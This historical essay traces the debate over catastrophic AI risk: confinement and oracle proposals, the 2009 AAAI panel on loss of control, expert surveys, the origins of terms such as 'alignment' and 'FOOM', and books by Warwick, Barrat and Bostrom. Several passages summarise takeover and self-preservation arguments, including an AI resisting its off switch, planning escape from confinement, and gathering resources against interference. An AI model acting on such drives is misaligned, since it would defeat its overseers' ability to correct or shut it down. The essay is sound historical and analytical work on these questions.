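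The reply is convincing about plans that people can't check, but people can check the recommendations of many useful tools. Competition may be a bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument, because a company that waits for a person to approve every step will be slower than one that lets the AI act. Developers have since turned language models that answered questions into agents that carry out tasks. Karnofsky later became more worried about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he helped to found, became a major funder of the institute he had criticised.

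### What people proposed to do

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), first circulated as a technical report in 2013, surveyed the many proposals made by then. It sorted them into measures for society, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and designs that would make an AI safe from within. It also described two routes to disaster. Machines might suddenly become far more intelligent or numerous, or people might gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer replace the machines. Several of the proposals, such as confinement, mainly address a dangerous system that its makers have recognised in time, and would do little about gradual dependence.

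| Kind of response | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Regulate research, give it up, or enhance people so that they can keep up | Countries and companies have reasons to defect |
| External constraints | Confine the AI or watch it with another AI | A more intelligent system may find a way round them |
| Internal design | Teach it human values, copy human psychology, or limit its motivation | Nobody knows how to specify or verify the result |

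In 2012 Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over the world and delay the singularity until people understood it better. The nanny would need enormous power, so its makers would have to solve much of the control problem before it could give them time to work on the rest.

For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, oracles and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation. One such weakness would be caring very little about the distant future, like the agent in the switch example that counts only its first ten days. Such an agent has less reason to disable its switch, but it is less useful for long projects.

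For the long term, they preferred human-like architectures and value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from evidence instead of following a fixed definition. They noted that human values are complex and that people are often unaware of their own. Simple definitions can fail badly. For instance, a machine that maximises the satisfaction of people's preferences might alter their brains so that they want only what is easy to provide.

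## What did expert panels and surveys conclude before 2014?

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. The president, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

AAAI asked the panel which advances were likely and when, including machines that might surpass human intelligence, and what researchers could do beforehand. It asked the panel to respond to concerns about "the potential for loss of human control", citing Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity and Asimov's laws. It also asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems.

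The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. According to AAAI, the chairs later met 17 of the others in person: Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Milind Tambe, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, David Waltz and Michael Wellman. The remaining six were Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone. Etzioni and Tambe had both worked on turning Asimov's First Law into a constraint on real programs. Nobody came from SIAI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on machine ethics, remarked that nobody from their field had attended either (Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). The panel therefore judged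 the futurists' ideas from their writings, with no futurist there to answer questions.

McAllester led a subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Waltz led one on ethics and law, and Tambe led one on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances. When the chairs reported, they called one of the three subgroups "Shorter-Term Challenges", and none had "timing" in its name. They gave no dates for future advances, although AAAI had asked about timing.

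### The second Asilomar meeting

The members corresponded by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a "fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also meant to recall the biologists' 1975 meeting there. They wanted AI researchers to show the same social responsibility, and hoped to write a report as clear as the biologists'.

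They then stressed how different the two situations were. The biologists had to deal urgently with a new ability to modify genes, and had recently paused some of their experiments. AI had no such emergency, since its progress had been gradual and AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs thought a study was worthwhile because people relied more on automation, AI tools were spreading beyond researchers, and public interest in radical outcomes was growing. Some panelists thought any sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an example.

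In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described another difference between DNA research and AI. Some DNA experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment dealt with much of that risk. He thought the technologies behind a dangerous AI system would be much harder to restrict because they also have ordinary uses, such as automated driving.

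### What the panel concluded about control

Horvitz and Selman's interim report, published in August 2009, described the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The control subgroup thought that the public, science fiction writers and futurists focused on extreme outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems and benefits. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

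The members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Verifying a system means showing, ideally by proof, that it will stay within stated limits. For example, an engineer can check every state of a simple lift controller and confirm that the doors never open between floors. Verification is much harder for a system that learns or meets situations its designers never listed.

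Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, in order to work out through technical research how likely each was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to the public, because if the term still needed a definition, the panel had a limited basis for calling the event unlikely. The members could reasonably have made the weaker claim that nobody had shown an intelligence explosion to be likely.

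The other subgroups recommended research on privacy, the transfer of control between people and machines, legal liability, and machines that appear to have feelings. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study individuals for a long time and then attack them secretly. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted work on defences to begin before there was evidence of one. The panel recommended both research and reassurance on loss of control, which was equally hypothetical. Perhaps the members found AI-assisted crime easier to imagine because people already wrote computer viruses.

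### The missing reasons

The chairs called their report "interim", but a final one seems never to have appeared. The 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still described the final report as not yet issued. AAAI's page on the panel offers only the interim report, slides from a briefing and a link to a newspaper article.

The panel therefore never fully explained its scepticism to the public, even though it had suggested doing so. The main clue to its reasons is the interim report's remark about disappointing progress. Slow progress is a good reason to expect human-level AI later, but it is little evidence of what such a machine would do once it existed, which was Good's question.

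The panel had no single careful argument to refute. Goertzel was still asking for one a year later, and Chalmers had not yet published his. The panel could reasonably decline to answer every scattered argument in a short summary. The report is good evidence of what leading AI researchers believed in 2009, but because it does not give their reasons, it is weak evidence about whether they were right.

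The report includes no votes or probabilities, so the word "overall" also leaves unclear how far they agreed. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, held a view that sounds quite different from its conclusion. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009) describes a July 2009 conversation in which McAllester said that computers would definitely outthink people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. He expected people to notice first that they could converse easily with computers, beginning with automated help systems that were actually helpful. He expected an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself, to come later.

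This is the nearest thing to a dissent on record, but McAllester was not responding to the interim report, which came out later. He could also have expected machines to improve themselves without expecting people to lose control of them. Fortnow rejected the whole idea because he believed no machine could reason as humans do.

The report's critics disagreed with it for different reasons. In a response written for the 2012 reprint, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel attributed the panel's outlook partly to frustration that the field had not had its long-awaited breakthrough. He thought one might still come soon and mentioned deep learning, then a small speciality that would soon transform the field, as a promising line of work. He warned that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions", but he mostly asked questions about control and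 did not argue that people would lose it.

Vinge also replied in that volume, and his response was surprisingly mild. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, and considered this the most important way to secure a good outcome.

Bill Hibbard, whose 2001 proposal Yudkowsky had criticised, objected to the reassuring tone. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010), he accepted that people might well keep control of the machines, but asked which people would have that control. A dictator, for example, could easily control an obedient robot army. He also feared that the rich would buy greater intelligence and use it to become richer still, until nobody else could catch up.

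### The newspaper version and Horvitz's later account

Many people heard about the panel from John Markoff's article in *The New York Times*, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which appeared in July 2009, before the interim report. Markoff opened with alarmed scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. He reported only later that they generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. Someone who read only the headline would have believed nearly the opposite of what the panel concluded.

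The scientists in the article worried mostly about other things, such as criminals using AI and machines taking jobs. Tom Mitchell, a panelist, told Markoff that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of data organisations collect on people's lives.

Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction. But the blogger who wrote *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) got the impression from it that the panel had focused on near-term issues, and thought the meeting sounded rather dull. Two weeks later he read AAAI's description of the panel's task, found it more ambitious than the article had suggested, and was impressed.

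The topic returned to a large AI conference in August 2013, when Stuart Russell chaired a panel in Beijing called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". Joanna Bryson wrote in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) that the hall was full, even on a Friday afternoon with no research talks left. The speakers disagreed about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. One said that catastrophes destroy only particular groups, and Bryson replied that groups are getting bigger.

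By Bryson's account, Russell urged AI researchers to follow the scientists who had helped end the American biological weapons programme, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun, who had also served on the 2009 panel, was extremely optimistic. Bryson recommended that designers avoid making machines sensitive to social status, so that a machine would neither suffer from serving people nor want to rule them. This would remove one motive for revolt, but not the one Omohundro described, which is unrelated to status.

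In 2014, Horvitz built on the 2009 panel by starting a project in which Stanford University would produce a new study of AI every five years for a century. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), says that the panelists were optimistic about AI's value and identified concerns for further study. It doesn't mention their scepticism about loss of control.

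Loss of control is one of 18 topics in the memo, and Horvitz treats it as an open question. He asks whether superintelligent machines could threaten humanity, whether this would happen slowly or quickly, and what might prevent it. He thought studies could calm people's fears either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. The memo is more cautious than the 2009 panel, which had suggested telling the public that such outcomes were improbable. This doesn't prove that Horvitz had changed his mind, because a research agenda naturally consists of questions. He still expected the concerns some people had raised about AI to matter less than delays in putting useful AI to work, which he said led to deaths in healthcare. He also worried that premature fear might slow or stop valuable research.

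### Three surveys

None of these documents says how likely the panelists thought a disaster was. Three surveys from the same years asked for numbers.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence and published the results in 2011. They asked when machines would pass the Turing test (be mistaken for a person in a typed conversation), do third-grade schoolwork, do Nobel-quality science and surpass people.

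They also asked how likely it was that the first machine to pass the Turing test would harm humanity if it were built by an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four respondents put the chance above 60 per cent for all three. Several respondents were more worried about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. They asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive if no global catastrophe halted progress, and how good or bad the consequences would be. Respondents tended to give weight to both extremes, very good and very bad.

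Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They contacted 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The table gives respondents' median estimate of the year by which machines would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of reaching the stated level.

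| Survey | Level | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and the Goertzels | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to go on to greatly surpass every person in most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave 18 per cent to "extremely bad" and 13 per cent to "on balance bad".

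### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to four groups, whose answers about catastrophe differed a great deal.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on general AI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
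| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the two kinds of conference sent about two-thirds of the replies, so the overall 18 per cent mostly reflects their opinions. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged only about 7 per cent. The other two surveys drew all their respondents from conferences, and people who think general AI is impossible rarely travel to a conference on it. But those who attend may also have thought harder about the subject, and a survey can't separate that effect from their original enthusiasm.

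The most-cited authors are probably the best guide to what leading AI researchers thought, but 71 of the 100 did not reply. If those 71 had answered 2 per cent on average, the figure for the whole group would have been about 4 per cent instead of 8, and if they had answered 20 per cent, it would have been about 17. Critics may have been especially unwilling to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

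The wording of a question can also change the result. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, organisers asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41 per cent said more than fifty years, and another 41 per cent said never. These attendees were more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but they were also asked about a more demanding ability, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

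*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, mentions Muehlhauser's suspicion that surveys of this kind include too many optimists to be very useful. Even a representative sample might not help much in predicting when AI would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded that experts had a poor record of making such predictions.

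The surveys' figure of 18 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome is not an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI, because such an outcome might also come from a war fought with AI weapons or from a dictator's misuse of AI.

The surveys and the AAAI panel also disagree less than they seem to. The most-cited authors gave machines a 50 per cent chance of greatly surpassing people within thirty years of matching them, but only a 5 per cent chance of doing so within two years, which fits the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion. A panelist who put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent could honestly have called it unlikely and agreed to reassure the public, while someone else might have been horrified by the same number. The interim report does not discuss how small a risk must be before people can ignore it.

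### More recent answers

AAAI organised another presidential panel in 2025. Its report was written by 24 people, and 475 answered a survey for it, though Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* describes the panel as hundreds of researchers. About three-quarters of the survey respondents thought developers were unlikely to reach AGI just by scaling up the methods of the time (AAAI, 2025). This survey question was about methods, so the answers can't show whether researchers had become more or less worried about control since 2009.

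A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in late 2023 is easier to compare with Müller and Bostrom's. It received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Their mean estimate for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 9 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. The mean is close to the 8 per cent that the most-cited authors gave ten years earlier, although the new sample was almost a hundred times larger.

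Grace and her colleagues also asked some respondents directly about loss of control. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others estimated the chance that AI would cause such an outcome for any reason, and their median was 5 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the question wording or random differences between the groups must have affected the answers.

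Opinions about timing can also go out of date quickly. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

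## Where did the vocabulary come from, and how did its meaning shift?

Most of the main terms in this debate were in use before the people usually credited with them took them up. Vinge made "singularity" famous in 1993, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had applied it to technological change in 1958. Ben Goertzel began using "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in about 2002 and learned later that a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the term in 1997. Shapiro and Shachter wrote about "value alignment" in a little-read paper of 2002, twelve years before "alignment" caught on. "Superintelligence" dates from 1822, when it referred to God.

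The table lists the earliest known use of each term in roughly its present form. Earlier uses may well turn up, particularly in the private messages of the extropians list.

| Term | Earliest known use | Meaning then | Later meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1822 | The intelligence of God | An intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field |
| Singularity | 1958, Ulam | A point beyond which accelerating technology would end human affairs as people know them | Also a limit to prediction, or an intelligence explosion |
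| Ultraintelligent machine | By 1965, Good | A machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person | The same, but most writers now say "superintelligence" |
| Artificial general intelligence | 1997, Gubrud | AI that rivals or surpasses the brain and can do almost any industrial or military task that needs intelligence | AI that can do most of what people can |
| Friendly AI | 2000, Yudkowsky | AI that stays beneficial to humans as it improves itself | The same, but most writers now say "aligned AI" |
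| Hard takeoff | By 2001, Yudkowsky | A passage to superintelligence within weeks or hours | Any fast passage to superintelligence |
| Existential risk | 2002, Bostrom | A threat to the survival or potential of intelligent life from Earth | A threat to the survival or potential of humanity |
| Alignment | 2002, Shapiro and Shachter | Matching an artificial agent's values to its user's | Making an AI system's goals or behaviour match what its designers or users intend |
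| FOOM | By 2008, Yudkowsky | One AI improves itself very quickly and overtakes everyone else | Often any hard takeoff |
| Loss of control | By 2008, AAAI | A public concern about AI | A category of risk in official reports |
| Control problem | By 2014, Bostrom | How the makers of a superintelligence could keep it from harming their interests | Sometimes only the part about outside restraints |

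### Three claims about the singularity

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Vinge credits the word "singularity" to von Neumann, as do Burden and colleagues. They may be right, but Ulam did not say whether he or von Neumann had used it. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence, but used none for the sentence about the singularity. He also did not mention intelligent machines.

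In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term technically, he was comparing the future to something unpredictable rather than something infinitely fast.

Vinge recalled that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His January 1983 article in *Omni* magazine is the earliest example of the term in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*. In the article, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Superhuman intelligence was essential to his version, and he wrote in 1993 that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

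By 1998, when Bostrom complained that people used the word for different things, it covered at least three claims:

- Technology is changing faster and faster.
- Beyond some point, nobody can predict what will happen.
- Machines will design better machines, in an intelligence explosion.

Any of these could be true without the others. Technology could keep accelerating for a century without any machine becoming able to design its successor, and an intelligence explosion could begin after decades of slow progress. If the resulting machine's only goal were to make paperclips, people could predict roughly what it would do with the planet, even if they couldn't predict how.

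The claims also differ mathematically. Something that doubles every year is about a million times larger after twenty years, but it never becomes infinite. Only growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, as in the fastest version of Good's explosion, can have a singularity in the mathematical sense. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge explained that he meant a place where some regularity breaks down or the rules change profoundly, not necessarily anything infinite.

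*Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, a 2012 post by a member of SIAI's staff, gives an example of someone confusing these claims. A potential supporter sent SIAI's summary of its argument to an AI researcher and asked whether the institute was serious. The researcher replied by criticizing Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change, which the summary did not mention. SIAI's argument was about an intelligence explosion, and many of its researchers had no firm opinion about the curves.

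The SIAI writer blamed this confusion on the success of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which had led most people to associate the word with accelerating change. But the book can't fully explain the association, which is older. Ulam used the word that way in 1958, and in a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains Vinge's singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. Also, not everyone associated Kurzweil with accelerating change. In 2011 a *New Yorker* writer described his singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind.

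In the AAAI panel's report, Horvitz and Selman presented the "technological singularity" as a utopian idea, best captured by Kurzweil, and put fears about the "rise of intelligent machines" at the opposite extreme. Yet Vinge, who had popularised the term, had listed human extinction among the singularity's possible results. The panel still considered Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but separately from the singularity.

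### Why SIAI became MIRI

The SIAI writer thought the institute would almost certainly keep its name for at least another year. But in December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January. (Burden and colleagues give the year as 2012.)

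SIAI therefore had to change its name, but it could choose the new one. Its announcement said researchers had told the institute they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had advised it to pick a very general name because its work might change. The institute's stated mission stayed the same, but it said the new name reflected a shift towards technical research. It had already passed its teaching of rational thinking to the Center for Applied Rationality. In February, MIRI (2013) described its new website as part of the same move away from "movement-building".

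The new name does not refer to danger. Many readers of the 2012 post had preferred "Center for AI Safety", which would have described the institute's work better. MIRI's choice was much closer to the advice of one reader, who warned that a name suggesting safety or friendliness would make newcomers think of Hollywood and recommended one that suggested advanced technical research.

Supporters mostly welcomed the name change. In the discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one recalled mentioning the old name in pubs and hearing "ah, Kurzweil!" Another thought that people who knew of Singularity University simply assumed the Singularity Institute was the same thing.

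### Intelligent machines and the end of the world

Good's definition requires superiority in all intellectual activities, including machine design, while Bostrom's requires it only in "practically every field", which leaves room for exceptions. Good's argument therefore works with Bostrom's definition only if we add that machine design is not one of those exceptions. Bostrom's definition is also broader because a superintelligence need not be a machine.

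Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced the older word "superintelligence" through the *Oxford English Dictionary* and newspaper archives. It began as a religious term, then came to mean paranormal insight and, by about 1876, great intellectual ability. In 1981 a newspaper announced a "coming debate" about creating superintelligence, which some people would see as a threat to the species and others as a natural stage of its evolution. Nerlich found that use of the word in books began to rise sharply in about 2014, and concluded that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had popularized it. The book almost certainly contributed, but part of the rise may be mentions of its title.

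The term "AGI" began as a book title. The blog New Savanna (2022) describes it as an attempt to rebrand AI to suit grander hopes. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he and his co-editor had been calling their book "Real AI", but he thought that name too controversial. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. The new term still distinguished their work from programs that did only one thing, without implying that everyone else's AI was fake. It was also neutral about danger, so people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it could both use it.

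The meaning of "existential risk" shifted in a way that affects which losses of control count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. Under that definition, the replacement of people by machines that built a flourishing civilisation might not be an existential catastrophe. Moravec, who welcomed such successors, would probably have agreed. Many later writers define the term by humanity's survival and potential, which makes the same event much easier to call a catastrophe.

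In the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, "FOOM" had a narrower meaning than it often has now. It meant that one AI would improve itself very quickly and far outpace the rest of the world. Hanson could therefore reject FOOM and still expect very rapid growth shared among many projects, which would be contradictory if the word just meant "fast".

### From Friendly AI to alignment

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the study of how to build AI systems that can plan in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. By this standard, a machine could be rude and still count as Friendly, while one that was pleasant only until it had enough power to do as it liked would be unfriendly.

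Some supporters worried that the ordinary meaning of "Friendly" would obscure its technical one. In the 2012 discussion of SIAI's name, one reader strongly objected to including the word because they thought people were very likely to misunderstand it. Another thought it would sound unsophisticated to newcomers, and a third jokingly suggested "Mom's friendly robot institute". These were mostly guesses by people who already knew the technical meaning, so they are better evidence of supporters' worries than of how outsiders understood the word.

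MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in drafts of its research agenda on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to one of its staff in the discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*. It published the agenda that December as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Stuart Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in an essay that November.

It is less clear whose idea the change was. The MIRI staff member recalled that Russell had suggested the term to the institute before anyone used it publicly. But when another participant asked Russell at an event, he said he had not coined it. Both accounts could be right, since Russell may have suggested a term he had found elsewhere. Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper is one possible source, but nobody has shown that he took it from there. Yudkowsky's institute was using the term in 2014, though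 he may not have adopted it himself until 2015, as claimed in the discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*.

The term "alignment" spread gradually. The researcher Paul Christiano still preferred "AI control" in 2016, although he later renamed his blog *AI Alignment*. A newsletter and an online forum adopted the word in 2018, and Brian Christian published a popular book called *The Alignment Problem* in 2020. Russell never used it consistently and later went back to writing about the problem of control.

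The terms "control" and "alignment" have always overlapped, although "control" suggests restraining a machine from outside, as with an off switch, and "alignment" suggests a machine that has the right goals and doesn't need restraining. The distinction is useful because restraints protect people only while they hold, and good goals are hard to verify. But Bostrom's control problem included choosing a machine's goals as well as limiting its abilities, and MIRI's idea of alignment included confinement. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" partly because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem.

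AAAI has since made control a part of alignment. In 2025 it announced a special track on AI alignment for its next conference. The track's topics, reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*, include methods for controlling increasingly capable systems and for monitoring a superintelligence. Bostrom had done the reverse, treating the choice of a machine's goals as one part of the control problem.

"Alignment" also doesn't specify whose interests count. In 2014 MIRI called a system aligned if it reliably pursued goals that were good for humanity. By July 2016 it was using the word for systems aligned with their operators' interests. A machine that served a dictator would be aligned in the second sense but not the first. One reader of Language Log complained that the real problem was the people who deploy AI systems. That criticism applies better to the second definition, since the first at least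 excludes the dictator's machine.

### Loss of control as an official category

"Loss of control" is ordinary English, so probably no one person coined it. Vinge wrote in 1993 of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but he meant progress as a whole rather than one disobedient machine. AAAI used the phrase "loss of human control" in 2008 when it set out its panel's task.

In their interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman used "loss of control" three times. They first mentioned novels and films about the loss of control of robots. They then explained that extreme predictions, hopeful or gloomy, frighten people because they often involve losing control of machines. Only the third use described the panel's own view, which was sceptical.

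The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" as the name of a category of risk, which it defines. The basic meaning has changed little, but in 2009 leading researchers used the phrase mainly for other people's fears, and now official advisers use it for a risk they assess themselves. That doesn't show that the advisers think it likely, since a risk assessment can include events that the assessors consider improbable.

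### Did the words affect how people responded?

Some people reacted to SIAI's name instead of its argument. Besides the researcher who criticised Kurzweil's curves, one reader of the 2012 post had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. But these are anecdotes from people who sympathised with SIAI, and another reader asked whether there was any "rigorous evidence" that it needed a new name. MIRI cited market research in its announcement but gave no figures. The old name may also have helped by attracting people already interested in the distant future.

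It is harder to show that the new vocabulary persuaded anyone. "Alignment" spread during the AI boom, so researchers might have become interested whatever the field was called. MIRI was also doing more technical work, which could have impressed them more than its new name did. A better test would have been to give researchers the same summary under different, randomly assigned names and compare their replies.

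Clearer terms would not have settled the main disagreements. Hanson and Goertzel understood what Yudkowsky meant by "hard takeoff" and "Friendly AI" and still thought he was wrong.

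## How did the books from 2013 on change which arguments were taken up?

In March 1997, seventeen years before *Superintelligence*, Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published a book predicting that machines would take over. The book received publicity. Salon (1999) called Warwick the futurist most likely to appear in the British news, and *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of a slightly revised edition, mentions coverage of his views and robots on BBC television and radio.

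*Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997) summarised the argument of Warwick's book the day after it came out. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster, so more intelligent machines would dominate people. He imagined rival countries handing their missile defences to intelligent networks. Each network might decide to fire first, and neither country could switch its own off without leaving itself exposed. He thought people already depended too much on the internet to switch it off. He predicted a life of slavery, with "human farms" run by machines.

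The part about dependence is reasonable, and close to what Cade had written in 1966. The ending is weaker, because Warwick explains in the article how machines could dominate people but not why they would want to farm them. In his book, he suggested that self-modifying machines might develop a "will to survive", but Omohundro's 2008 argument, that a machine would protect itself as a means to almost any goal, was more general. John Durant, who reviewed the book in the *New Statesman*, asked why Warwick carried on with his research if he believed his own thesis.

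The publisher of *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) promised robots with the brain power of a cat "soon" and said that robots could be as intelligent as humans within ten years. According to the publisher, the book called for an urgent treaty against the proliferation of such machines. Neither prediction came true on time, and no treaty or research programme followed.

Martin Rees had more standing as a scientist when he published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but he worried much more about engineered diseases than about AI. He was also sceptical of the singularity, which Burden and colleagues call "perfectly reasonable" because the idea had neither a formal framework nor observations to support it. His book may have made human extinction a more respectable subject, but it gave readers little reason to worry about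 AI.

### Barrat's reporting

James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013. Barrat, a documentary film-maker, took his main arguments from Good, Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and added interviews and travel. His chapter on the intelligence explosion, for instance, begins with a drive through Virginia, where Good had lived since the 1960s (extracted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). The book opens with a story about a self-improving AI that starts planning its escape after its makers disconnect it from the internet. The story combines Vinge's doubts about confinement with Omohundro's account of why a machine would try to escape.

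Reviewers disagreed about how fairly Barrat treated the other side. A reviewer who knew him personally wrote in Scientific American's review, *Our Final Invention*, that he stated the case for and against. In his own review, *Our Final Invention*, the blogger Peter (2014) thought that Barrat was not curious enough about why many experts disagreed, and that he dismissed critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. Peter described the book as a slightly more organised but less rigorous version of Yudkowsky's ideas, and doubted that it would change the mind of anyone who already had an opinion.

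### What Bostrom added

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July 2014. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that came before, including Barrat's. Bostrom joined mostly familiar ideas into a single argument.

1. A machine could pass from about human level to superintelligence quickly.
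2. The first project to get there could then become powerful enough to do as it liked with the world.
3. Its machine could have almost any final goal, and most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference.
4. Tests beforehand might not reveal a bad goal.
5. Unless its makers get the goal right in advance, the likely result is therefore an existential catastrophe.

For the first step, Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort going into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). People supply most of the effort until what he called the crossover point, after which the system does. If the system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and improvement stays equally hard, growth is exponential. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. The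 formula makes the old disagreement about Good's intelligence explosion easier to state but doesn't settle it.

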